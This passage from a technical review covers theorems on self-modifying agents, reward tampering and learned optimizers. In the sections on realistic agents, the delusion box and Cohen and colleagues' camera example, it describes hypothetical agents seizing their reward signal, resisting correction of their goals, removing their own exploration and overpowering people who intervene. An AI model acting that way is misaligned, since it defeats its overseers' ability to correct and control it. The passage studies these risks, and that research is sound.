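Their main example is an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether someone has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designers expect the agent to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it instead type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

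Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play would earn an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well and might collect only 0.1 per step in actual reward, for a total of 1. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of value function, and each gives a different answer.

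| Value function | Utility function used to score the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Its present one, in the main definition | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

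The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. No policy can score more than 1 per step, and a policy that always selects a utility function that always equals 1 achieves that maximum, so changing the goal is optimal. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward, could produce agents of this kind. The theorem does not settle whether the agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving this score, which could make it hard to stop, or would not care whether anyone shut it down.

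The *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy. Designers can easily build one by treating the agent as separate from its environment and assuming that its actions affect only the outside world. The agent does not try to change itself, but it also sees no harm in doing so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that damages its own computer by running into a rock. If the rover ignores how the damage would affect its later choices, it has too little reason to avoid the rock.

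The *realistic* agent considers how each change would affect its later choices and scores the results by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function.

The proof starts with an agent considering a new policy that, after some possible observation, would make a worse choice than the original policy. The agent foresees this and could expect strictly more utility by selecting the original policy again, so an optimal agent rejects the new one. Any policy it does select must therefore act optimally in every situation the agent might reach, and the same reasoning then applies to the next step.

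Self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent may still change itself, for example by adopting faster code that makes the same choices, or a policy that would behave badly only in situations that never arise. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This holds even for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that harm them.

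Everitt and colleagues call their positive result nearly tautological, since they define the realistic agent by the quantity they want it to maximise. The result is still useful because the other two definitions look natural but don't ensure that the agent keeps its goals. However, the result assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which an agent studying its own neural network might not.

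The result also implies that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a wrong utility function, for the same reason that it will not change the function itself. Some agents are designed to update their utility function as they learn what people want, but a realistic agent of this type would prefer to stop learning and keep its first guess. Designers may also make an agent try unfamiliar actions so that it doesn't settle on false beliefs about the world. These trials usually lower its expected utility, so the agent may remove the part of itself that makes it explore.

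### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Everitt and colleagues show what certain agents would do, but Omohundro's argument is supposed to apply to almost any rational agent. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Arguments like Omohundro's can rely only on means-rationality, because they make no assumptions about which ends an agent has.

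In a critic's simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves her goal, and she knows that she will otherwise lose it before the second day. She paints all day and never presses the button. On the second day she does not paint, but she no longer has the goal, so she is not neglecting the means to any of her ends. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never violates means-rationality.

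In the discussion under the forum post *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the critic replies that Marian's mistake is deciding not to press the button. When she decides, she still wants a blue wall, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself now of means it will need later, as Marian would if she threw away the paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure can occur only after the agent has given up the goal. The critic sees no reason for the exception, since irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the failure has happened yet.

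The critic has the stronger argument about agents like the one in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. A realistic agent adds up utility over all future steps using its current utility function, so it values a blue wall on the second day by that function even if it will want something else by then. Another reader in the same discussion points out that an agent that looks only one step ahead would behave differently. If two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes, the short-sighted agent has no reason to prefer either, while an agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make has a clear reason to avoid the change.

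In the discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and does not predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. The objection is only that an agent that abandoned its goal would not be making a mistake in its reasoning about means. Southan also accepts that developers might well build systems that protect their goals, for reasons unrelated to rationality in general.

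The theorem is therefore still valid, but the objection makes it less useful as a prediction. Being intelligent does not make a system realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Whether a system judges its future by its present goal depends on how people designed and trained it, and they would have to examine it to find out.

### Agents that choose slightly badly

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly, which no real system does in a complicated world. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but allows small errors. It defines an *ε-optimizer* as an agent whose choice at the start falls short of the best achievable discounted total by at most ε. The possible loss starts at ε and grows exponentially with time.

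Suppose that by step t the agent has changed into something that will lose an amount δ from then on, compared with the original policy in the same situation. Seen from the first step, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's total error at the start is at most ε, so γ^(t−1) × δ can be no larger than ε, and δ can be no larger than ε/γ^(t−1). The agent also cannot lose more than the maximum total. The worst-case expected loss at step t is therefore

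min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first choice is within 0.01 of perfect on a scale with a maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 the possible loss has reached the maximum of 10, so the agent could by then be worthless by its original standard.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes very close to this limit. It switches to a new policy at every step. In this example, the policies for the first 66 steps would each earn a utility of 1, so a 66-step test would show flawless performance. Every later policy would earn nothing. The discounted total from the start is still about 9.99 out of 10, so the first policy easily qualifies as near-perfect.

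This can happen even if errors don't build up from one generation to the next. The agent gives so little weight to distant steps that ruining them counts as a small mistake, and self-modification lets a small mistake at the start determine which agent makes all the later choices. An agent that could not modify itself and always chose actions within 0.01 of the best would still be within 0.01 at step 67. An agent that discounts the future less deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the bound takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum of 100.

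Errors in what an agent knows or wants, by contrast, cause a loss whose upper limit stays constant over time. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at every step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, that is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 67. The factor of two appears because the agent may overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one. The limit stays constant because the agent preserves its slightly wrong goal, just as a perfect agent would preserve the right one. Tětek and colleagues prove similar constant limits for agents with slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world and for agents that discount the future too steeply.

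So an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal can do less damage in the long run than one that has the right goal but chooses slightly imperfectly. The second agent's goal may change even though nobody rewarded the change and the agent never intended it.

These figures are worst cases, not predictions for a typical agent. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any step and that no person ever corrects it. They limit only the size of the error, so an agent whose mistakes are random, and as likely to help later steps as to harm them, might do much better. However, the bound is an average over everything the agent might observe, so it does not rule out rare, severe losses. With the same numbers, an agent could lose all its future utility after an observation with a probability of one in a thousand, and its expected loss would still be below 0.01.

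How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people care a tenth as much about what happens 22 steps from now as about what happens now, a loss at that point matters as little to them as it does to the agent. But designers often include a discount factor to make the calculations manageable, even though they care about the distant future. The agent then gives little weight to the steps where the loss becomes large.

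### When the goal is the reward itself

An agent can keep its goal and still tamper with its reward. The chess agent's original utility function is the reward that arrives through the text interface. A realistic version of the agent would refuse to replace this function with a constant 1, but it could alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 after every move. The original function assigns this a value of 10, compared with 6 for honest play. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out, because it covers changes to the utility function, not to its input.

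Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this possibility in 2011 with a thought experiment called the *delusion box*, which Hibbard describes. The box sits between the environment and the agent, and the agent can program it to change any observation, including the reward. Using the box to raise the reward is a form of reward tampering.

Ring and Orseau compared the value of using the box with the value of leaving it alone. P is the agent's probability that the box exists, and r is the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), which assumes that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box. With r = 0.6, the agent should use the box once P exceeds about 71%. The agent can become almost certain that the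 box exists by exploring its surroundings.

The same conclusion holds for an agent that seeks observations showing that it has reached some goal, and for one that tries to predict its next observation correctly. Ring and Orseau argued that a fourth type, which seeks knowledge, would not consistently use the box. Hibbard points out that these arguments, though written in a formal style, are not complete proofs. But the argument about the reinforcement-learning agent needs few assumptions, since that agent only has to compare a guaranteed reward of 1 with something less.

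Hibbard's remedy is to define the agent's goal in terms of the world instead of its observations. The agent builds a model of its environment from its experience, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with the way people care about those they can't currently see. Someone who wants a pet to be happy would gain nothing from a convincing film of a happy pet, because the film doesn't change their beliefs about the animal.

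Hibbard works through an example with three on–off variables, s, r and v. The agent can observe s and v but not r, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches r. Since r always repeats the previous value of s, an agent that keeps watching s can be right every time. The agent also has a delusion box that lets it replace its observations of s and v with any values. The variables follow a regular pattern, but at each step s has a 1% chance of breaking it. If the agent uses the box, it may miss such a break and start choosing wrongly. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave the box off, because its utility depends on r and it needs accurate observations to estimate r.

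The proof covers only this example, not a general class of agents, and it depends on the environment being partly random. If the environment were fully predictable and the agent had learned it exactly, further observations would have no value to the agent, and it would no longer have that reason to avoid the box.

A harder problem is to connect the goal with the model of the world that the agent learns. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function must contain a description that the agent can later match to part of its model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. The agent would have to find the man and his health in its model. If it matched "health" to the entry in a hospital database, it could raise its utility by editing the database, and it would protect that mistaken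 goal as carefully as the right one.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna used causal diagrams to sort out these cases. Arrows in such a diagram run from the agent's decisions to whatever they affect, and eventually to the reward that the agent maximises. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one such chain runs through the reward function and another through the information that the function receives, so a capable agent may have a reason to tamper with either.

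Breaking the two chains requires different changes to the design. An agent that scores all predicted futures with its present reward function gains nothing from later having one that gives higher rewards, which is the same principle as in the 2016 theorem. If the agent also foresees how a new reward function would alter its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the present one, and so to resist correction. If it ignores this effect, it has no such reason, which makes it easier to correct but leaves it exposed to accidental changes, like the ignorant agent. Neither design removes the motive to falsify the inputs. Removing it requires a reward that depends on what the agent believes about the true state of the world, as in Hibbard's proposal.

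Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both explanations fit all the evidence so far. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, and it will find that the second is right. From then on it can get the highest reward by controlling the camera, and people who might take away the card become an obstacle.

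Suppose again that honest work earns 0.6 per step, and that trying the card loses the agent one step of work if the first explanation is correct. With γ = 0.9, trying the card is worthwhile if the agent gives the second explanation a probability above about 13%. With γ = 0.99, about 1.5% is enough, because the agent gives more weight to the full reward it could receive in later steps. An agent that plans only one or two steps ahead would need to be far more confident in the second explanation.

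Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably intervene in its reward, with potentially catastrophic results. They assume that the agent can think of explanations at least as well as people can, plans rationally to find out which one is true, and has no strong built-in preference for the one its designers intended. They also assume that the agent loses little by testing explanations and can prevail over people who try to stop it. They describe designs that might avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people and agents that are cautious about unfamiliar actions.

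Critics dispute whether the argument applies to the systems that developers train. It assumes an agent that forms explanations of where its reward comes from and then plans to get more of it. In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may be aimed at something other than reward. A program that learned chess this way might be trying only to win games, and a card in front of the camera would not help it win.

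## Experiments with learned optimizers and learned learning rules

Learned optimizers are among the simplest trained systems with a self-improvement objective. An optimizer is the rule that changes a neural network's parameters during training. At each step, it turns the gradient, which is the slope of the loss (a measure of error) with respect to each parameter, into an update. The usual optimizers are short formulas designed by people. The best known, Adam, averages recent gradients and scales each update by their typical size, and users normally tune its learning rate for each task. A *learned optimizer* replaces the formula with a small neural network, which an outer loop trains to be good at training other networks.

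### The two loops

Let w be the parameters of the network that the inner loop trains, ℓ its loss and g(t) the gradient at step t. The learned optimizer is a function U with parameters θ of its own. The inner loop applies U for N steps:

w(t+1) = w(t) − U(g(t), …; θ)

The dots stand for other inputs, such as averages of past gradients. The outer loop scores θ by the loss at the end of the run, averaged over many tasks, and adjusts θ to lower that score:

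L(θ) = average over tasks of ℓ(w(N))

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − β × (estimated gradient of L at θ(k))

Here k counts the outer loop's updates and β is its step size. Some designs use the average loss during the run instead of the final loss. A learned optimizer typically has thousands of parameters, whereas Program B in the earlier toy example chose only the learning rate. The same small network usually computes each model parameter's update separately, so it can train models of any size.

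The outer gradient is hard to estimate when N is large. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked it out for the simplest case, where θ is just a learning rate η and the inner loop runs for T steps:

dℓ(w(T))/dη = −g(T) · Σ [I − ηH(T−1)] × … × [I − ηH(i+1)] g(i)

The sum covers every step i from 0 to T − 1, and H(j) is the curvature of the loss at step j. Changing η alters every update, and each later step multiplies the effect by another factor of I − ηH. If these factors are larger than 1 in size, their product grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the earlier toy example, a learning rate of 1.1 makes each factor −1.2, so the slope of the final loss with respect to η is about 1,300 after 10 steps and about 2 × 10¹⁸ after 100. Real training also uses a random batch of examples at each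 step, and when small early differences grow this much, two runs with the same θ can give huge outer gradients that point in different directions.

Metz and colleagues also give the example of the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has one valley at w = 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. They started an optimizer at w = −1.2 and varied its momentum, the share of past updates that it carries into the next one. With low momentum, the optimizer stopped in the first valley. With slightly more, it reached the second, and with even more, it swung between the two before settling in one. When the optimizer ran for only a few steps, the final loss changed smoothly with momentum, but when it ran for many steps, the final loss jumped at certain momentum values. Near a jump, the slope of the final loss with respect to momentum is enormous and is a poor guide to how much a change in momentum would help.

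Cutting the run into short pieces keeps the gradient small but can bias it. When the team used short pieces to tune Adam's learning rate on a small image classifier, the outer loop moved the rate away from a nearly optimal starting value and worsened the results. The early pieces favoured a higher rate and the later ones a slightly lower rate, and their combined effect was to move the rate in the wrong direction.

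Many later projects instead use *evolution strategies*, which estimate the gradient from scores alone. The outer loop draws a random nudge ε with standard deviation σ, trains models with θ + ε and θ − ε, and calculates

[L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] × ε / 2σ².

Averaging this over many nudges gives the slope of a smoothed version of L without the long product of factors. But each estimate requires at least two training runs, so training an optimizer on long runs and large models takes a lot of compute.

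### VeLO

The range of training tasks matters as much as the method. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) trained optimizers on subsets of a pool of about 6,000 small machine-learning tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. Optimizers trained on few tasks did poorly in these tests, but performance improved and became more consistent as the number of training tasks grew.

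Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) took this approach much further in *VeLO*. They trained their optimizer for about four weeks on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. The training tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. In VeLO, a larger network processes a whole block of parameters from the model being trained and sets the weights of a tiny network, which calculates the update for each parameter in the block.

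The team tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to those used in its training. They ran it for 10,000 steps and estimated how many steps Adam, with its learning rate tuned for each task, would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more elaborate version of Adam.

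VeLO did less well on problems unlike those it was trained on. It was trained on runs of at most 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 later. As runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, its performance fell relative to other optimizers. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps with VeLO gave better results than 184,000 with a tuned version of Adam. But in runs of 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than Adam and worse than it had in shorter runs.

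VeLO also fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and very few of its training tasks were even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though VeLO used four times as many examples per step. VeLO's training also included no reinforcement-learning tasks. When the team used it to train a simulated four-legged robot, the robot walked less well than with Adam under one training method, and under another the robot learned only to stand still.

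### The re-evaluation

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons: classifying images, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers, all at their default settings.

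For each task, the researchers ran every optimizer several times and recorded its median performance at 75% of the time allowed. They used the best median as the target and measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. They set separate targets for training data and for validation data, which the optimizer does not train on. Scores could range from 0, for an optimizer that never reached a target, to 1, for one that was always the fastest.

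| Optimizer | Speed score, training targets | Speed score, validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, told the full number of steps | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told three-quarters of that number | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Two momentum methods | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Rezk and colleagues concluded that three claims about VeLO had failed, including the claim that it needs no tuning. Users have to specify in advance how many steps the run will have, and this number affected the results. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but not for advertisements. With three-quarters of that number, the reverse happened.

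They also rejected the claim that VeLO finds better solutions. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss on molecules and the lowest validation loss on images, but other optimizers did better in most of the remaining comparisons. The last claim was that VeLO trains faster. Adam reached all four training targets, while VeLO reached only one at either setting.

VeLO was the fastest optimizer by validation score, which complicates this conclusion. Rezk and colleagues suggest that it benefited from being worse at its own objective, fitting the training data. Some of the models were overfitting, so further progress on the training data made them worse on new data. If they are right, VeLO's advantage would disappear on tasks where models do not overfit. Four tasks are too few to settle how often VeLO is useful, but they do show that its large advantage on 83 tasks chosen by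 its developers did not carry over to a different benchmark, even against optimizers that nobody had tuned for that benchmark.

If VeLO halved the compute needed for every training run, it would have to replace 8,000 TPU-months of ordinary training to save the 4,000 TPU-months used to create it.

### Cheaper optimizers that transfer further

Later work has greatly reduced the compute required. *Celo2*, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) introduced in February, needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of outer training. The outer loop used four tasks, each training a tiny network to classify 8-by-8-pixel images, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps.

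The team improved transfer by having the optimizer learn less. Celo2 sets the direction of each update, and the code rescales the update to a standard size. The user chooses the learning rate and the schedule for reducing it, as with Adam. An earlier version also learned the schedule and failed on large tasks. Celo2 uses Adam for some parameters and includes a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that adjusts the updates to each matrix of parameters so that a few directions do not dominate. A simpler version without either addition trained a language model stably but less well, so part of Celo2's performance comes from human designs.

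Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it was trained on. They tried seven learning rates for each optimizer that needed one. Celo2 remained stable and outperformed both VeLO and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run in Celo2's own training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. It also matched AdamW in training agents to play Atari video games, where VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

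*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) addressed the problem of long runs. Outer loops usually start every training run from a new random network, so they train the optimizer mostly on early steps, which it soon handles well, and little on later steps, where errors have built up. The paper's method, ELO, saves the network's state at the point in a run where its loss was lowest. Some later runs start from that saved state and continue into the steps where the optimizer had begun to fail.

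Frequent restarts from these difficult points made the outer gradients noisier and could make training collapse. To stabilize training, ELO first trains the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, comparing the direction and size of their updates. It then gradually replaces imitation with the usual score, so that the learned optimizer can outperform the one it imitated. Muon was the best optimizer for Celo2 to imitate.

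The ELO version of Celo2 took less than seven GPU-hours to train. It did better than tuned AdamW on all the image and language tasks that Huang and colleagues tried. It also reached a lower validation loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss, although ELO had clearly improved on the original Celo2. On the image tasks, the learned optimizers overfitted at the level of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that worked best for AdamW, and they needed much stronger augmentation to do well.

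*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes an optimizer that took even less compute to train, at 0.87 GPU-hours. It learns how much weight to give gradients from different periods of the past. It was trained on runs of only 160 steps, but when used to train a small language model for 100,000 steps, it reached a validation loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam.

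These comparisons somewhat favor the learned optimizer. Choi and colleagues left the hand-designed optimizers at their default settings and used Adam for the input and output layers of the language models. On a second language model, the learned optimizer's loss was only 0.4% lower than Adam's. When the learned optimizer handled every layer of that model in a speed test, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. A user with a fixed amount of computer time might therefore do better with Adam.

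### Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

Training a learned optimizer is an optimization problem, so a learned optimizer can replace Adam in the outer loop. If better optimizers produce better successors, the gains could compound.

In an early attempt in 2020, Metz and colleagues used a finished learned optimizer to train new ones from random starting parameters. Over 10,000 outer steps, it did about as well as hand-tuned Adam. The test resembles a swap test between a learned improver and a hand-designed one. The result is good evidence of transfer, since none of the optimizer's training tasks involved training an optimizer. Its performance got worse beyond 10,000 steps, the length of the runs it had trained on.

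The team compared this to the first compiler that could compile its own source code. But compiling its own code does not make a compiler better, and a learned optimizer could likewise train a successor that worked but was no better.

The following year, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam from the process. They started with ten learned optimizers with random parameters and used them to train one another. About every three hours, they compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's parameters, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, they then chose a different member of the group at random to take over the training. The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

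At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly because random optimizers were training them. After several days, the best ones matched Adam run with a single learning rate for all tasks. Progress then sped up, and the group eventually outperformed Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

Compounding gains could explain this acceleration, which the team describes as a positive feedback loop, but so could the poor starting point. An optimizer with random parameters trains so poorly that replacing it with any competent one would speed up progress. Metz and colleagues did not report the same experiment with Adam doing the outer training, so the results don't show whether the group became better than Adam at training optimizers or only caught up with it. They also reported performance only on the kinds of task used for training.

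VeLO provided a harder test. In an appendix to the VeLO paper, Metz and colleagues used it to train other learned optimizers of increasing difficulty:

- For optimizers that each had to handle only one task, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two of three cases when the team used evolution strategies. In the third case it diverged.
- For a simple optimizer that had to handle four small image tasks, VeLO matched Adam with a tuned learning rate.
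- For an optimizer with VeLO's own design on the same four tasks, it diverged. Using four times as many samples for each outer gradient made training much more stable, but VeLO still did worse than well-tuned Adam.
- In a full-scale attempt to reproduce itself on about 4,000 machines, VeLO quickly diverged. It did make steady progress when it trained the simpler 2020 optimizer in the same setting.

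VeLO's training tasks included learned optimizers, but it still could not produce its own successor. The team concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". They also excluded the training of learned optimizers from the 83 tasks behind VeLO's headline results, so those results do not measure how well it does this. If gains compounded at all, they did so only within the 2021 experiment, which started from optimizers that could barely train anything. The more recent ELO method still uses hand-designed AdamW in its outer loop.

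### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

An outer loop can also learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is a rule for learning from rewards. The rule specifies what an agent should predict, such as the total reward that will follow an action, and how its behaviour should change after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) learned such a rule on toy environments alone, and the rule could also train agents to play Atari games reasonably well.

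Oh et al. (2025) scaled up this idea at Google DeepMind and published the results in *Nature*. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network called the meta-network. It takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and sets the loss that the agent minimises. Some of the agent's predictions have no predefined meaning, so the outer loop can determine what is worth predicting.

The meta-network started with random parameters. A large group of agents, each in its own environment, used it to update their behaviour and predictions. The outer loop measured how well the agents performed and worked back through their updates to find which changes to the meta-network would have raised their rewards. It repeated this until agents using the meta-network learned quickly. The researchers then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch.

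The DiscoRL team discovered one version of its learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the training set produced Disco103. The team then tested both versions on three environments that neither had seen: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. DiscoRL performed well in unseen environments, including ones with very different observations and actions, and with larger agents than those used to discover it. It matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. Performance rose with the number and variety of training environments. The agents' predictions, whose meaning the team had not defined in advance, carried information about coming events, such as large rewards.

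Two independent studies of Disco103 suggest that its advantage depends on the setting. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, an older human-designed algorithm, on six tasks with five agents each. DQN had the higher average score on four tasks, including the games Breakout and Space Invaders, and Disco103 had the higher score on Qbert and Seaquest. All four of these Atari games were in Disco103's training set, but Gaspard's agents were much smaller, received the contents of the game's memory instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in the original Atari evaluation. The results therefore show how the rule performs with small agents and short runs, and provide little evidence of how it performs under the conditions it was built for.

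Gaspard also discovered a new rule using 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. On each of the six human-designed tasks, agents using this rule did better on average than agents using the untrained meta-network, but worse than DQN. This suggests that some of what a rule learns from random games can carry over to human-designed tasks, though this rule came from a single run with far less training than DiscoRL had.

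The second study examined Disco103's internal state, which changes throughout an agent's training. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, repeatedly erased this state while agents learned Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. Normally the rule worked even when Luo multiplied all the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. With its state erased, it no longer worked when the rewards were much smaller than usual. The rule had apparently learned to adjust to the scale of an agent's rewards during training, which is useful in new environments.

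Luo also found that an apparent advantage of the rule came from a difference in how much experience the methods stored. When he reversed the effect of the controls in Catch, agents using Disco103 recovered much better than agents using DQN, which stored more experience from before the reversal and kept learning from it. When Luo gave both methods equal storage, DQN recovered slightly better, and its lead grew when he cleared the stored experience at the moment of the reversal.

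### An objective that the learned rule cannot change

All of this transfer is between training problems. Celo2 can train a language model after being meta-trained only on tiny images, which is general competence within its field, but it can only calculate updates. Its size is also fixed, so it cannot undergo the unlimited growth in capacity that Wang and colleagues analysed.

The outer objective is fixed too. A learned optimizer or meta-network affects only the parameters of the models it trains. It cannot access the code that calculates its score or choose its own tasks. Even in the 2021 experiment, where optimizers trained one another, people had written the tasks and the rule for selecting optimizers. None of these systems could have tampered with its evaluator, so these experiments provide no evidence about whether agents that can edit their own tests would do so. Testing whether an outer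 loop can give more capable models an incentive to influence their own scores requires different experiments.

The choice of score can still have unwanted effects. The outer loop scored VeLO only on the loss at the end of a run, so the loss sometimes stayed level or even rose for part of the run before dropping sharply near the end. A user who stopped early could be left with a poor model. This was not reward hacking, because VeLO did reach a low final loss, which is what the score measured.

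The 2020 optimizer acquired a less obvious tendency, a bias towards small parameters that nobody had specified. Its outer loop rewarded low loss on validation data, where models with small parameters often do better. Metz and colleagues then ran it on the loss ½(x − y)², where every point with x = y is equally good. Adam went to the nearest such point, while the learned optimizer drifted along the line towards x = y = 0. The bias therefore persisted on a problem that did not reward it.

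That preference is harmless, but an optimizer that favours some solutions over others with equal loss can affect what kind of model training produces. Metz and colleagues wrote that they had no good way to tell which preferences a learned optimizer had acquired. They cited a suggestion by Evan Hubinger and others that learned optimizers could cause "alignment drift", in which an advanced AI system behaves in ways its creators did not intend. They did not consider this an immediate danger from their own optimizer, but advised researchers to keep it in mind as learned optimizers become more powerful.

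## Experiments with automated search for architectures and algorithms

Besides tuning an optimizer, an outer loop can choose the design, or *architecture*, of the network that the inner loop trains, or write the whole learning algorithm. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide such systems into three parts. The *search space* is the set of designs the system can propose. The *search method* picks designs from this set, and the *evaluation method* scores them, usually by training each network and measuring its accuracy on validation data. Improving any part can raise the final score, so a good score alone does not show that the search method works.

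### The first controller and the random baselines

Zoph and Le (2016), two researchers at Google Brain, started the modern work on this problem with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They used a small neural network, the controller, to write each design as a series of choices. For every layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), with four options for each. That makes 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network, not counting the extra connections the controller could add between layers.

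The system trained each proposed network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's reward, R, was the cube of that accuracy. Its parameters θ then moved in the direction

average over designs of (R − b) × ∇ log P(design; θ)

where P is the probability that the controller gives to a design and b is a running average of earlier results. A design that beats the recent average becomes more likely, and so do designs that share its choices.

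The search trained 12,800 networks. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took 800 GPUs two weeks. Zoph and Le then tuned the training settings of the best design and measured it once on separate test images. Its error was 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier network of a similar type, a difference of 9 of the 10,000 test images. A newer hand-designed network had already reached 3.46%. The gain was clearer in a second search, for a component of a language model. The winning component lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 66.0 to 62.4, and also worked well in a model that predicted text one character at a time.

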